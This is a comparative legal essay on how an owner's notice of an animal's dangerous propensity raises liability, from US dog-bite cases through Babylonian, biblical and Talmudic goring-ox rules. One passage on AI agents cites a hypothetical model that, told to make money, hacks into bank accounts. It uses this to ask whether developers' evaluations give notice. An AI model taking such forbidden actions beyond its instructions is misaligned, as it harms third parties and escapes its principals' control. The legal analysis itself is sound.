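# Liability that rises with an owner's notice of an agent's dangerous propensity

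## How notice changes an owner's liability

An owner's liability for an animal often depends on what the owner already knew about it. Suppose two dogs each bite a visitor and cause the same injury. One had never shown any aggression, while the other's owner had watched it snap at visitors for months. In many legal systems, the first owner may owe nothing or only part of the loss, while the second owes all of it and sometimes a penalty. The difference is notice, meaning information that makes an owner legally answerable for knowing of a danger, whether or not the owner attended to it. Lawmakers have written rules of this kind for goring oxen, for the slaves and children of a Roman household, and for dogs and horses. Lawyers now ask whether similar rules would suit AI systems that act on their own.

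In *Collier v Zambito*, New York's highest court rejected a claim against owners who had no notice that their dog was dangerous. On December 31, 1998, the family's dog, Cecil, bit a twelve-year-old guest in the face while Mary Zambito, one of the owners, held the dog on a leash. She had invited the boy to let Cecil smell him, and nobody involved knew of any earlier bite or threat. Writing for the majority, Judge Ciparick (2004) remarked that barking and running around "are what dogs do", but accepted that growling, snapping or baring teeth can reveal a dangerous dog before it has bitten anyone. A jury might therefore have heard the case if the Zambitos had seen Cecil snap at earlier guests. If the jury had then found that they knew he was dangerous, they would have been liable despite the leash.

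Notice matters less in some states. LawInfo's *What is the One Bite Rule for Dog Attacks?*, a guide for the public, lists 31 US states with strict-liability laws for dogs or other domestic animals, and 16 with what is popularly called the "one bite" rule, under which liability depends on the owner's notice. A California statute makes the owner liable for a bite in a public place, or on private property where the victim had a right to be, whatever the owner knew. Notice still matters there for injuries other than bites, such as a fall when a dog jumps on someone.

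### The parts of a notice rule

Any such rule requires an agent, a being that does harm of its own accord. An owner who sets a dog on a caller has attacked the caller, so it doesn't matter whether the owner had warning that the dog was dangerous. The answerable owner is whoever the law makes pay, usually the person who owns the agent but sometimes the person who keeps it. The propensity is the agent's tendency to act in a certain harmful way, as shown by its past conduct. Notice connects the owner to that propensity, and the consequence is whatever changes for the owner once they have notice.

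An owner who has been warned can also escape or limit liability in some cases. A warning may lapse after the agent has behaved well for long enough. If the agent passes to a new owner, the law has to settle whether the warning passes with it. Some laws have let the owner surrender the agent to the victim instead of paying.

Section 509 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an unofficial but influential summary of American common law, states the rule in two sentences, though they don't cover how an owner can escape liability. The California Court of Appeal quotes them in *Ruth Mildred Drake v. Robert Dean, et al* (1993). The owner here is the possessor of a domestic animal, and the animal is the agent. The possessor has notice if they know or have reason to know that the animal has dangerous propensities abnormal to its class. Under the first sentence, a possessor with notice is liable for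 the harm the animal does, even after taking "the utmost care" to prevent it. The second limits this liability to harm that results from the propensity the possessor knew or had reason to know about. So an owner who knows that a dog leaps at bicycles is strictly liable to the cyclist it brings down, but not to a dinner guest it bites without warning.

The phrase "abnormal to its class" compares the animal with others of its kind. Under the Restatement, owners must guard against the ordinary dangers of that kind even if they have had no warning about the individual animal. Anyone who keeps a bull, for example, should know what bulls are like and take care accordingly.

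### Negligence, strict liability and damages

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a motorist who causes a fatal collision by looking at a phone instead of the road. The plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the victim an injury the law recognises. Defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably anticipate. A dog's owner can be negligent without any earlier warning that the dog was dangerous. Under section 518 of the Restatement, an owner who sees the dog about to attack someone and makes no reasonable effort to stop it is liable, even if the dog had always been gentle.

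Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. The Restatement's example is a dog that habitually jumps up on visitors in play. If the owner knows of the habit and the dog knocks a visitor down and breaks the visitor's hip, the owner is liable even if the owner was careful.

Ruth Drake, a Jehovah's Witness going from house to house, broke her hip when a pit bull named Bandit ran at her in a driveway and knocked her over. Her companion testified that Robert Dean, one of the dog's owners, had admitted that Bandit "had a habit of jumping on people"; Dean denied saying it. The trial judge instructed the jury only on strict liability, and the jury found that Bandit had no dangerous propensity and decided for the owners. The California Court of Appeal reversed, holding that Drake was also entitled to argue negligence and that the trial judge was wrong to require notice of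 a dangerous propensity for that claim. Notice is one fact among several in a negligence case. The law requires more care when an owner has reason to expect more harm, and the animal's past behaviour is part of that reason.

Under either kind of liability, the usual award is compensatory damages, which aim to restore the victim to their position before the harm. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a neighbour's property may owe the neighbour $3,000. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others, but they reserve these for particularly bad conduct, typically conscious disregard of a known risk. If an owner has seen a dog maul two visitors and still leaves the gate unlatched to avoid buying a new latch, a third victim might recover punitive damages as well as the hospital bill. The Congressional Research Service notes that constitutional and statutory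 limits can cap punitive awards in the United States.

### Actual and constructive knowledge

Actual knowledge is what the owner in fact knew, while constructive knowledge is what the law treats the owner as knowing because a reasonable owner would have found it out. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), a pension dispute in which the deadline for suing ran from the date of "actual knowledge". Sulyma, a former Intel employee, had received messages pointing to documents that showed how much of the company's retirement funds was in hedge funds and similar assets. Sulyma had also repeatedly visited the website that held many of those documents, but did not remember reading them. The Court held that people have actual knowledge only of what they are aware of, "however close at hand the fact might be". It left open other ways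 of proving awareness, such as records that someone had viewed a document and evidence of wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding the truth).

Under a rule that accepts constructive knowledge, Sulyma's unread documents would be enough if a reasonably diligent person would have read them. New York has such a rule for animals, and two recent cases show its scope. Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, needed several operations after Stephen and Michelle Goodfellow's dog bit her shoulder on their porch. Stephen Goodfellow testified that he had never seen the dog growl or bare its teeth. Two other postal workers swore that it had repeatedly snarled and slammed itself against the windows during deliveries, and that anybody at home would have known. In *Flanders v. Goodfellow*, Judge Halligan (2025) concluded for the state's highest court that a jury could find that the Goodfellows should have known.

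Less than a year later, in *Scala v Lopez*, trial judge Molé (2026) dismissed a strict-liability claim on evidence that looks similar at first. A neighbour and a mail carrier described vicious barking and growling, but neither said that the owners had been present or been told about it. Their statements were also defective in form, though Molé thought them of little value in any case. A dog's alarming behaviour in front of other people does not give its owner notice if nothing connects what they saw to what the owner saw or ought to have seen.

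### Four forms of escalation

Notice can raise an owner's liability in four ways.

Notice can make an owner liable who would otherwise owe nothing. New York had a rule of this form from 2006 until 2025, under *Bard v. Jahnke*. In that case, a carpenter was repairing a dairy barn when a breeding bull that nobody had mentioned charged and slammed him into the pipes of a stall. He could not recover for negligence, because the court held that an owner's liability for a domestic animal depended solely on whether the owner knew or should have known of its vicious propensities. Such an owner was strictly liable. Any other owner owed nothing, apart from exceptions the court added later, such as one for farm animals that stray.

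Notice can raise an owner's liability from partial to full payment. In Jewish law, the owner of an ox with no established record of goring pays at most half the damage, while the owner of a forewarned ox pays in full.

Notice can replace liability based on fault with strict liability. The Restatement takes this approach, and New York adopted it when Halligan overruled *Bard*'s bar on negligence claims. A New York owner without notice is now liable only if careless, while an owner with notice is liable regardless. According to a dissenting judge whom Halligan quotes, some 36 states already recognised negligence as a separate ground for such claims by 2015.

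Finally, notice can make an owner liable to punitive damages or a criminal sentence, in addition to compensation. These punishments usually require recklessness, not just constructive knowledge. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on what companies can be said to know, describes recklessness as "conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Dog Bite Law's *One-bite rule defined* cites Marjorie Knoller, whom a jury convicted of second-degree murder after a fatal mauling in 2001, as proof that an owner can face such a charge when the dog had acted aggressively but never bitten anyone before.

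One legal system can use several of these forms at once. An American dog owner may be liable for carelessness before any warning, strictly liable after it, and open to punitive damages for ignoring it. How much liability rises with notice also matters. Under *Bard*, a victim could lose the whole claim by failing to prove what the owner knew. Where negligence remains available, a victim who fails to prove notice can still seek compensation for the owner's carelessness.

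### Reasons for grading by notice, and the main objection

One reason liability rises with notice is fairness to an owner who did not expect the harm. American courts generally presume a dog to be "tame, docile and harmless until the contrary appears", a phrase the California Court of Appeal quoted from an older case. Keeping an apparently gentle dog is common in a neighbourhood, but keeping one known to be dangerous adds a new risk, and it seems right that the owner should bear the cost.

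The other reason for raising liability after a warning is that it pushes the owner, who is best placed to use the information, to take precautions. A warned owner knows which animal to watch and what it is likely to do, and can therefore fence the yard, muzzle the dog or get rid of it. Guarding every animal against every possible act would cost far more and prevent little harm.

The main objection is that such a rule can reward ignorance. Halligan argued against *Bard* that if only notice creates liability, owners have "little reason to familiarize themselves" with what their animals might do, and injured people bear the loss. Precautions can even count against the person who takes them. The Zambitos shut their dog Cecil in the kitchen when guests came, and two dissenting judges thought a jury could treat this as a sign that they knew he was dangerous. The majority accepted the explanation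 that he barked. Constructive knowledge is the obvious remedy, since it holds owners to what they should have found out. It works only as far as a court can determine what a reasonable owner would have discovered, which is easier with a dog that throws itself at the front window than with a danger that appears only when someone looks for it.

### AI agents and evaluations

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out tasks, with limited human direction. The developer trains the model behind it and the deployer puts it to use, though one company may do both. Either could be held liable as the owner, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a new Colorado law that apportions fault between them in certain discrimination claims. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should rely on objective standards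 because AI agents lack human-like intentions. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a user who tells a model to make money. The model then hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. A victim who sued the developer for negligence would have to show that the harm was foreseeable, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects to be difficult when agents act unpredictably. If the developer had seen the same model try to break into accounts during an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, the developer would look much more like the owner who has seen the dog snap. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that courts in product cases already admit a company's internal safety reports to prove knowledge or foreseeability, but a developer that never ran the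 test would have no such report.

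## What the owner of a goring ox paid before and after warning

Some of the oldest surviving rules on an owner's notice come from Eshnunna, a kingdom east of the Tigris that Hammurabi of Babylon conquered. Archaeologists found its laws on two clay tablets on the outskirts of Baghdad in 1945 and 1947. The laws are older than Hammurabi's own collection, according to *The Laws of Eshnunna* (Yaron, 1988), but how much older is uncertain. Both collections set payments in silver by weight, with sixty shekels to the mina.

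### Payments in silver at Eshnunna and Babylon

Sections 54 and 55 of the Eshnunna laws deal with an ox that was known to gore. If the ward authorities had warned the owner but he failed to guard the ox and it killed a free man, he paid two-thirds of a mina, or 40 shekels. If it killed a slave, he paid 15 shekels. Sections 56 and 57 set the same two sums for a vicious dog.

Hammurabi's laws follow the same pattern. In the edition by CDLI, an online library of cuneiform texts, law 250 mentions no warning and gives the victim's side no claim when an ox walking through the street gores a man to death. Law 251 concerns an owner whose city quarter has told him that his ox gores. If he neither blunts its horns nor keeps it under control, and it kills a free man's son, he owes half a mina (30 shekels). Law 252 sets the payment for a slave at a third of a mina (20 shekels).

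The Eshnunna tablets contain no rule for a first killing. Albrecht Goetze, their first editor, thought the collection left out cases that carried no punishment. Yaron disagrees, because two of its other provisions reject a claim, but he thinks the result at Eshnunna was probably the same as under law 250. If so, an owner owed nothing before a warning, as in New York under *Bard*, and a fixed sum after one.

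Under both collections, the warned owner of a goring ox paid the same amount as a man who caused a death in a brawl. That amount was 40 shekels at Eshnunna and, for a victim of the highest class, 30 shekels in Hammurabi's laws. For comparison, a man at Eshnunna paid 60 shekels for biting off another's nose and 10 for a slap in the face.

The warning in these laws is an official act. They contain no rule making an owner liable because a neighbour complained or because he had seen the ox charge. It is less clear whether a warned owner could escape payment by showing that he had taken reasonable precautions. Richard Haase, a historian of cuneiform law, preferred to think he could. Yaron thinks it more likely that the official warning made the owner liable whatever he did afterwards.

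Section 58 treats another warned owner much more harshly. If the ward had told a man that his wall was sagging, and he did not strengthen it and it killed a free man's son, it became a capital case under a decree of the king. Scholars have struggled to explain why the owner of a wall risked his life when the owner of an ox paid 40 shekels. Goetze answered that animals are unpredictable and people can be expected to keep away from them, whereas the owner of a sagging wall can always prevent the accident. Yaron objects that a loose dog may surprise its victim, while a wall stays where it is and the whole ward probably knew about it. The legal historian Martin David argued instead that the ox, unlike the wall, has a will of its own and acts independently of its owner.

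David's answer would mean that an owner is less to blame for a being that acts of its own accord, even after a warning. But Yaron finds no recognition of an animal's will in either collection, and the owner's fault is the same with an ox as with a wall, since he was told of a danger and did nothing. Yaron suggests that the difference comes from the rules' origins. The courts had long dealt with oxen in the customary way, while a king may have issued the decree on walls after one especially outrageous collapse. The wording supports this explanation, because the section on walls cites a royal decree, unlike those on oxen and dogs.

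### Stoning, death and ransom in Exodus

Under Exodus 21:28–32, an ox that gores a man or woman to death must be stoned, and nobody may eat its flesh. The owner "is not to be punished", in the translation used in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Goring Ox*. But if the ox was in the habit of goring and the owner had been warned but failed to guard it, he must die too, unless he pays a ransom for his life. The same rule applies when the victim is a child. When the victim is a slave, the owner pays the slave's master 30 shekels, and the ox must still die.

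Verses 35 and 36 deal with an ox that kills another ox. If the live ox's owner had no warning, the two owners sell that ox and divide both the money and the carcass. If the ox was known to gore and its owner did not guard it, he must give an ox for an ox, and he keeps the dead one.

| Case | Before notice | After notice |
|---|---|---|
| Eshnunna: ox kills ox | Owners divide the live ox's price and the carcass | No separate rule |
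| Eshnunna: ox or dog kills a person | No rule stated | 40 shekels; 15 for a slave |
| Hammurabi: ox kills a person | No claim | 30 shekels; 20 for a slave |
| Exodus: ox kills a person | Ox stoned; owner goes free | Ox stoned; owner dies or pays a ransom; 30 shekels for a slave |
| Exodus: ox kills ox | Owners divide the live ox's price and the carcass | Owner gives an ox for an ox and keeps the carcass |

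The rule for dividing the two oxen is so nearly identical in Eshnunna and Exodus that scholars have looked for a connection. Yaron thinks both drew on legal customs common to the ancient Near East. He notes that Roman jurists handled the same accident differently, by asking which animal had attacked first. Jacob Finkelstein, whose study of these laws appeared in 1981, agreed there must be a link but thought nobody could yet reconstruct it. *How Exodus Revises the Laws of Hammurabi* treats the biblical laws as a reworking of Hammurabi's and cites the rule about children as support. Hammurabi's laws sometimes punished a man through his child. If a badly built house collapsed and killed the owner's son, the builder's son was put to death. Exodus handles a child's death just like an adult's. Such a reworking may explain the verse about children, but it cannot explain the division of the oxen,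 because Hammurabi's collection has no such rule.

Only Exodus requires the ox to be stoned, and it does so whether or not the owner had notice. Finkelstein saw an animal's killing of a human as a kind of treason against the order of creation, in which humans rule over animals. Yeshivat Har Etzion, a rabbinical college, also treats the stoning as punishment. It argues in an essay that if danger were the only reason for killing the ox, the owner could slaughter it in the usual way and eat the meat.

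Jackson (1974), in *The Goring Ox Again*, offers the more practical explanation that the community originally stoned the ox to protect itself, and that the idea of punishing animals came later. Stoning was not the penalty for homicide in biblical law, where the victim's kin killed the murderer, probably by the sword. In the older stories, a crowd stones someone when it feels threatened. At Sinai, for example, the people are to stone any man or beast that touches the mountain, so that nobody has to touch the offender. Jackson thinks the ban on eating the ox's meat follows from the way the animal died, since Exodus also forbids the flesh of animals torn in the field.

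Stoning the ox meant that even an owner who had received no warning lost the animal and its meat. Jackson cites the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who thought this loss was meant to make owners more careful.

The ransom is also unusual because Numbers 35:31 forbids accepting one for the life of a murderer. *Source of Law in the Biblical and Mesopotamian Law Collections* (Heger, 2005) discusses the ox's owner as an apparent exception. Yaron attributes the exception to the fact that the owner did not plan the death. Jackson thinks the victim's kin decided whether to accept a ransom and how much to demand, and that the owner had to pay the full amount without bargaining.

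The rabbis held that a human court could not execute a man for a killing he had not directly committed, so the judges always imposed the ransom, which went to the victim's heirs. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Goring Ox*, Rabbi Ishmael set the ransom at the value of the victim's life, while Rabbi Akiva set it at the value of the owner's, because the owner was buying back his own life. Maimonides concluded from Akiva's view that if two people owned the ox and both had been warned, each had to pay the full ransom.

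### Half damages and the cap

The goring rules in Exodus cover only oxen that kill. The rabbis extended them to other animals, to bites and kicks, and to injuries that the victim survives. They worked out the payments for lesser harm in Bava Kamma, the Mishnah's tractate on damages, and in the Talmud. The Mishnah is a collection of Jewish law compiled around 200 CE, and the Talmud records later debate on it.

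Under Mishnah Bava Kamma 1:4, the owner of an ordinary ox, one not yet forewarned, pays half damages "from its body", meaning out of the value of the goring ox. If the ox is worth less than half the damage, the victim can recover only the ox's value. Full damages for a forewarned ox come from the rest of the owner's estate. Roman owners could similarly limit their liability by handing over the animal that had done the harm.

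Suppose an ox worth 60 kills an ox worth 200, and the carcass sells for 40. The loss is 200 − 40 = 160. The owner of an ordinary ox owes half the loss, up to the value of his ox, so he pays 60 rather than 80. The owner of a forewarned ox pays the full 160. In general, if L is the value of the live ox, V the former value of the dead one and C the price of its carcass, the owner of an ordinary ox pays the lesser of (V − C)/2 and L, and the owner of a forewarned ox pays V − C.

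Because of the cap, how much a warning raises the owner's payment depends on the value of the ox. The owner of a goring ox worth 500 would pay 80 before the warning and 160 after it. The owner of a worn-out ox worth 10 would pay 10 before and 160 after. Before a warning, then, the owner of a cheap ox has the least to lose by letting it wander, even though it can do just as much harm.

The rabbis derived half damages from the biblical rule that the two owners divide the live ox and the carcass, but the two rules give the same result only when the oxen were worth the same before the goring. If the live ox is worth L and the carcass is worth C, each owner leaves with (L + C)/2, so the owner of the goring ox loses (L − C)/2. If the dead ox had been worth V, half the damage is (V − C)/2, which equals that loss only if L equals V. In the rabbis' own illustration, translated by Torah in Motion,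 a Jewish educational organisation, both oxen were worth 200 and the carcass is worth 50. Each owner leaves with 125 and has lost 75, which is half of the 150 in damage.

The literal rule gives odd results when the oxen differ in value. In the example where the goring ox is worth 60, the pool is 100 and each owner takes 50. The owner of the goring ox loses only 10, while the owner of the dead ox loses 150. If the goring ox were worth 30, less than the carcass, each owner would take 35, and its owner would gain 5. If it were worth 500, each would take 270, and the owner of the dead ox would gain 70.

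Moshe Greenberg, a biblical scholar, concluded that the rule in Exodus was always meant to make the owners share the loss equally, and that oxen of equal value were only its model case. Yaron is reluctant to read the Talmud's solution back into a rule some two thousand years older. He thinks the original limit was half the value of the surviving ox. He suggests two possible reasons for dividing the animals. The owners might be equally innocent or equally at fault, so that sharing the loss was fair. Or there might have been no witnesses to say which ox started the fight, and the rabbis had a rule that disputed money should be divided when nobody could prove a claim to it.

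After a warning, the goring ox's owner loses the same amount under the biblical and rabbinic rules in this example. Under the biblical rule, he gives an ox worth 200 and keeps the carcass, worth 40, so he loses 160. The rabbis had him pay the 160 in money and let the dead ox's owner keep the carcass.

Under the rabbis' rules, if two ordinary oxen injure each other, the owner whose ox did more damage pays half the difference, up to that ox's value. If the oxen did damage of 100 and 40, for example, he pays 30. When an ox wounds a person, its owner pays for the damage itself but not for pain, medical care, lost work or humiliation, which a human attacker would also owe.

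A human attacker also pays full damages for a first offence. Schick, in *Negligence and Strict Liability in the Babylonian and Palestinian Talmuds*, discusses Mishnah Bava Kamma 2:6, under which a person "always stands forewarned" and pays in full even for harm done while asleep. The lower rate of half damages is for owners, who are liable for what another creature decided to do.

### Compensation or a fine

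Two Babylonian rabbis disagreed at Bava Kamma 15a about why an owner with no warning pays half the damage. Rav Papa held that the half payment is compensation. He thought oxen are not presumed safe without guarding, so anyone who lets one loose should pay for all the harm it does, but the Torah requires only half because the ox has no record yet. Rav Huna, son of Rav Yehoshua, held that the half payment is a fine. He thought ordinary oxen are presumed safe, so the owner would otherwise owe nothing, but the Torah imposes a fine to make him guard his ox more carefully.

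Both rabbis would charge the owner in the worked example the same 60. But Papa holds that the owner has already fallen short of the care that keeping an ox requires, so the warning only ends a discount. Huna holds that the owner had done what people normally expect and that the payment is meant to get a little more care out of him, so the warning creates a debt that did not exist before.

The disagreement matters most when the owner confesses. In Jewish law, people who confess must pay any compensation they owe, but not a fine. An owner who reports to the court a first goring that nobody saw owes 60 if half damages are compensation. If they are a fine, he owes nothing and the victim bears the whole loss. Once the ox is forewarned, the payment is compensation on either view, so an owner who confesses owes 160.

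Treating the payment as a fine gives an owner a reason to confess before anyone else comes forward, because confessing exempts him from paying, but the victim then loses the money. The incentive is weaker if witnesses who appear later can still make him liable. At Bava Kamma 75a, the rabbis Rav and Shmuel disagree about whether they can. Rav holds that the confession still protects the wrongdoer, and Shmuel holds that it does not.

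The Talmud tests both views against the Mishnah, which describes the injured party as sharing in the payment. This easily fits Papa's view, under which the victim gives up half of what he is owed. It is awkward for Huna's, because a victim who was owed nothing and receives half has not shared in any payment. The Talmud answers on Huna's behalf that the phrase refers to the fall in the carcass's value after the animal's death, which the victim bears.

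The Talmud nevertheless rules, with Huna, that half damages are a fine. Judges in Babylonia lacked the ordination they needed to impose fines, so a victim there could not collect half damages in court. But if he seized the owner's property himself, the court would not make him give it back.

### How well the owner had to guard

Mishnah Bava Kamma 4:9 covers an owner who tied his ox with a halter or shut it in properly, but whose ox got out and did damage. Rabbi Meir holds him liable whether the ox was ordinary or forewarned. Rabbi Yehuda holds him liable for an ordinary ox but not for a forewarned one, because the rule in Exodus applies to an owner who has not guarded a known gorer, and this owner has guarded his. Rabbi Eliezer says the only way to guard a forewarned ox is to slaughter it.

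Yehuda's ruling seems backwards because it excuses the owner of the more dangerous animal. The Talmud explains it at 45b by distinguishing two levels of care. The lower level is enough to hold the animal in ordinary conditions, like a door that withstands a normal wind. The higher level must also hold it in unusual conditions. The halter and the closed pen provide the lower level.

On this explanation, Meir assumes, like Papa, that oxen need guarding. Because the owner of an ordinary ox is liable, he must take at least the lower level of care, so the further demand to guard a known gorer must mean the higher level. Meir then applies the higher level to ordinary oxen too, because Exodus uses the same word for goring in both cases. Yehuda assumes, like Huna, that oxen are normally safe. If the owner of an ordinary ox must pay even so, the Torah must require the higher level of care for that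 ox. Yehuda reads the second demand, about the forewarned ox, as relaxing the standard for that ox, under a rule of interpretation that one extension following another has a limiting effect.

This is a technical argument from the wording, and it would leave the public less protected from known gorers than from other oxen. A later rabbi, Adda bar Ahava, reduced this problem by saying that Yehuda excuses the owner only from the half of the payment that the warning added. The owner of a forewarned ox that breaks its halter therefore still pays the half he would have paid for an ordinary one. Rabbi Eliezer ben Yaakov gives a fourth opinion, that an owner who has taken the lower level of care is exempt whether the ox is ordinary or forewarned.

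The Talmud gives two explanations for Eliezer's view that a forewarned ox should be slaughtered. One is that such an ox can no longer be guarded. The other, from the Babylonian rabbi Abaye, compares the ox to a vicious dog or a rickety ladder, which nobody should keep in the house because the Torah forbids bringing bloodshed on one's home.

Jackson suspects that Eliezer preserved the original law. The ancient Greek translation of Exodus blames the owner for not destroying the ox, while the standard Hebrew text blames him for not guarding it. In Hebrew the two verbs differ by one letter. Jackson prefers the Greek version because an ox shut in permanently is nearly useless to a farmer, and one man guarding it could not control it. He thinks the sensible course was to slaughter the ox while the owner could still keep the meat and hide, since he would lose the meat after a fatal goring. Yaron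 reads Eliezer's words more narrowly, to mean that an owner may keep a forewarned ox alive but is liable if it gores again, however well he had tied it up.

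## How an ox became forewarned, for which acts, and for how long

An owner owed full damages only if his ox was already forewarned when it gored. The rabbis based the forewarning procedure on Exodus 21:36, which describes an ox known to gore "from yesterday and the day before yesterday".

### Three gorings on three days

Hadran's *Bava Kamma 23*, part of a daily Talmud course, translates Mishnah Bava Kamma 2:4, in which two second-century rabbis disagree about when an ox becomes forewarned. Rabbi Yehuda requires testimony that the ox gored on three different days, while Rabbi Meir requires only three gorings, even if all happen on the same day.

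Meir reasoned that if three gorings at long intervals make an owner liable in full, three in quick succession should do so all the more. His opponents cited a rule of ritual purity in reply, according to Hadran's *Bava Kamma 24*. A woman who sees blood outside her usual period on three successive days becomes impure, but one who sees it three times in a single day does not. Meir answered that this rule rests on its own verse in Leviticus and does not extend to oxen.

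Maimonides sided with Yehuda, ruling in *Damages to Property*, a part of his law code, that an ox that gores a hundred times in one day is still not forewarned. A note to the translation explains that something may have upset the ox that day. In *Two Comments on the Presumption of a Mu’ad Ox*, the rabbi Michael Abraham gives a reason for each view. A burst of attacks may be a passing fit, which supports Yehuda. But attacks spread over a long time may be coincidence, since even rare events recur given enough time, and this supports Meir.

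The rabbis also disagreed about which goring first costs the owner full damages. Abaye found three earlier days in the verse, so he applied its words about an owner who "has not secured" the ox to a fourth goring. Rava found only two earlier days and applied the words to the third. If each goring does 100 of damage and the ox is worth at least 50, the owner pays 50 for each of the first three gorings under Abaye's reading, or the first two under Rava's, and 100 for the next. Maimonides agrees with Abaye, charging full damages for harm done after warnings on three days.

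### Testimony before the court and the owner

According to the Jewish Encyclopedia, two witnesses were required. The Tosefta, a collection of early rabbinic law that supplements the Mishnah, required them to testify before both a court and the owner. If the court heard them without the owner, or the owner heard them outside court, the ox remained ordinary.

An owner who had watched his ox gore three times would therefore owe only half damages for the next goring if nobody had testified in court. In requiring more than actual knowledge, the procedure resembles the official warning at Eshnunna and differs sharply from New York's rule, under which constructive knowledge is enough.

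Taragin's *Is the Mu'ad Process Purely Empirical?* discusses why the court had to take part. Tosafot, a set of medieval commentaries, treat the requirement as ordinary procedure, because any claim for money needs a court to hear the evidence. Maimonides thought the court itself creates the forewarned status, and that only judges ordained in an unbroken line from Moses can do so. On his view, no court has been able to declare an ox forewarned since that line ended.

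The rule that the owner must attend is also unusually strict. A Jewish court normally hears testimony in front of the accused but can go ahead without him if, for example, he is ill. Nimukei Yosef, another medieval commentary, allows no such exception when witnesses come to forewarn an ox.

### The ox's habit or the owner's warning

The rabbis asked whether the three days of testimony were meant to establish that the ox is a habitual gorer or to warn its owner to guard it. These purposes differ because an ox can be dangerous without its owner knowing, but the same testimony usually serves both. To separate the two, the rabbis imagined a case in which all the witnesses come to court on one day.

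Suppose an ox gores on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, but nobody testifies until Thursday, when a different pair of witnesses describes each goring. On Friday the ox gores again and does 100 of damage. If the testimony is meant to establish the ox's habit, the ox is forewarned and the owner owes 100, because the court has heard that it gored on three different days. If the testimony is meant to warn the owner, he owes only 50, because he can object that nobody testified against him until Thursday and that he is entitled to warnings on three separate days.

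By Friday this owner knows as much as an owner who heard the witnesses on three separate days. If he still owes only half, full liability must depend on more than what he knows. One plausible reason for spacing out the warnings is to give the owner a chance to mend his fence after each one, so that he pays in full only after repeated failures.

The rabbis looked for an answer in a rule about false witnesses, who had to pay what they had tried to make someone else pay. Suppose a separate pair testifies to each of three gorings, and the owner would owe full damages of 100 for the third. If all three pairs turn out to be lying, the pair that described the third goring owes the owner 50, the half damages that its testimony alone would have cost him. All three pairs share the other 50, because together they tried to make the ox forewarned.

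This would be unfair to the pair who described the first goring if the others came on later days, since those first witnesses could not have known that others would follow. The rule therefore seems to assume that all the witnesses came together. If so, one day of testimony is enough to forewarn an ox, and the testimony's purpose must be to establish the ox's habit.

Rav Kahana pointed out a gap in the proof, since even witnesses who came on the same day could say they wanted only half damages for the goring they described and knew nothing of the others' plans. One answer was that the witnesses had been signalling to each other. Rav Ashi answered that they had come one straight after another.

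Ravina suggested instead that the witnesses recognised the owner but not the ox. Because half damages come out of the goring ox's own value, witnesses who could not identify it could only have been trying to make the owner pay in full. The Talmud asks how they could forewarn an ox they could not identify, and answers that they tell the owner he has a goring ox in his herd and must guard the whole herd. This warning alerts the owner to a danger without establishing that any particular animal habitually gores, so Ravina's answer comes close to treating the testimony as notice after all.

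According to Hadran's summary, the discussion concludes that the testimony concerns the ox. Maimonides leaves the matter in doubt. If three pairs of witnesses testify on one day, he rules that the owner pays only half damages for a later goring, but if the victim has already seized the full amount, the court lets him keep it.

*Talmudic and American Tort Liability* (1968), a comparative study, quotes the view that scienter, the keeper's knowledge of an animal's dangerous propensity, is the basic doctrine behind forewarning. This view fits well if the testimony is meant to warn the owner, but less well if it is meant to establish the ox's habit. It also doesn't explain why an owner's private knowledge has no legal effect.

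Taragin also suggests that forewarning may be a formal change in the ox's legal status. The best evidence is the view of the Ri, a medieval commentator cited by Tosafot, that a goring counts towards forewarning only if the law requires payment for it. On this view, an ox that gores three ownerless animals remains ordinary, even though it has shown the same temper as one that gores three of a neighbour's animals, and its owner may have seen it happen. The ox's habit and its owner's knowledge can't explain that result.

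Commentators who think forewarning depends on the ox's habit disagree about whether the gorings reveal a vicious nature or create one. If they reveal it, the ox was already dangerous when it first gored, yet the third goring does not make the owner liable for the unpaid half of the earlier damage. This suggests that what he could have known at the time still matters, even if the testimony is formally about the ox.

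### Which victims and occasions a warning covered

An ox was forewarned only for certain kinds of harm. Under Mishnah 4:2, as translated in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 37*, an ox might be forewarned for its own species but not for others, for people but not for animals, or for small animals but not for large ones. The owner pays full damages for the kind of victim the warning covers and half for any other. The warning can also be limited to certain days. Rabbi Yehuda ruled that the owner of an ox forewarned for Sabbaths pays full damages for a goring on the Sabbath and half for one on a weekday.

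An ox might have a reason to behave differently on the Sabbath. The medieval commentator Rashi explained that it does no work that day and so feels its master's yoke less. The Jerusalem Talmud suggests that the ox takes people for strangers because they wear different clothes that day.

Rav Zevid and Rav Pappa disagreed about whether an ox that has gored three oxen, but has no record with donkeys, is forewarned for donkeys. Their versions of the Mishnah differ by one letter, the Hebrew for "and". Zevid read the text as describing an ox that is forewarned for its own species and has shown that it leaves other species alone. Without such proof, he treated the ox as forewarned for every species. Pappa read the text as a general rule that an ox forewarned for its own species is not forewarned for others. If the ox then does 100 of damage to a donkey, its owner owes 100 under Zevid's reading and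 50 under Pappa's.

Each rabbi argued that the other's version made part of the Mishnah pointless. Zevid said that if an ox forewarned for oxen isn't forewarned for donkeys, the Mishnah wouldn't need to add that an ox forewarned for calves isn't forewarned for bulls. Pappa replied that people might otherwise assume an ox that had attacked one member of a species would attack any of them. Pappa objected that under Zevid's version, an ox that gores people would obviously be forewarned for animals too, so the Mishnah wouldn't need to discuss it. Zevid replied that this clause concerns an ox that was forewarned for both and had since stood near animals three times without goring.

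Maimonides adopted Pappa's rule, which presumes that an ox is not forewarned for kinds of victim it has not yet injured. The rule favors the ox's owner at the expense of the owner of the first donkey the ox injures.

An ox can also become forewarned without goring any one species three times. According to Maimonides, an ox that gores an ox, a donkey and a camel on three different days is forewarned for "all". The Maggid Mishneh, a commentary on Maimonides, takes "all" to mean those three species. The Ra'avad, an early critic of Maimonides, thought it meant every species.

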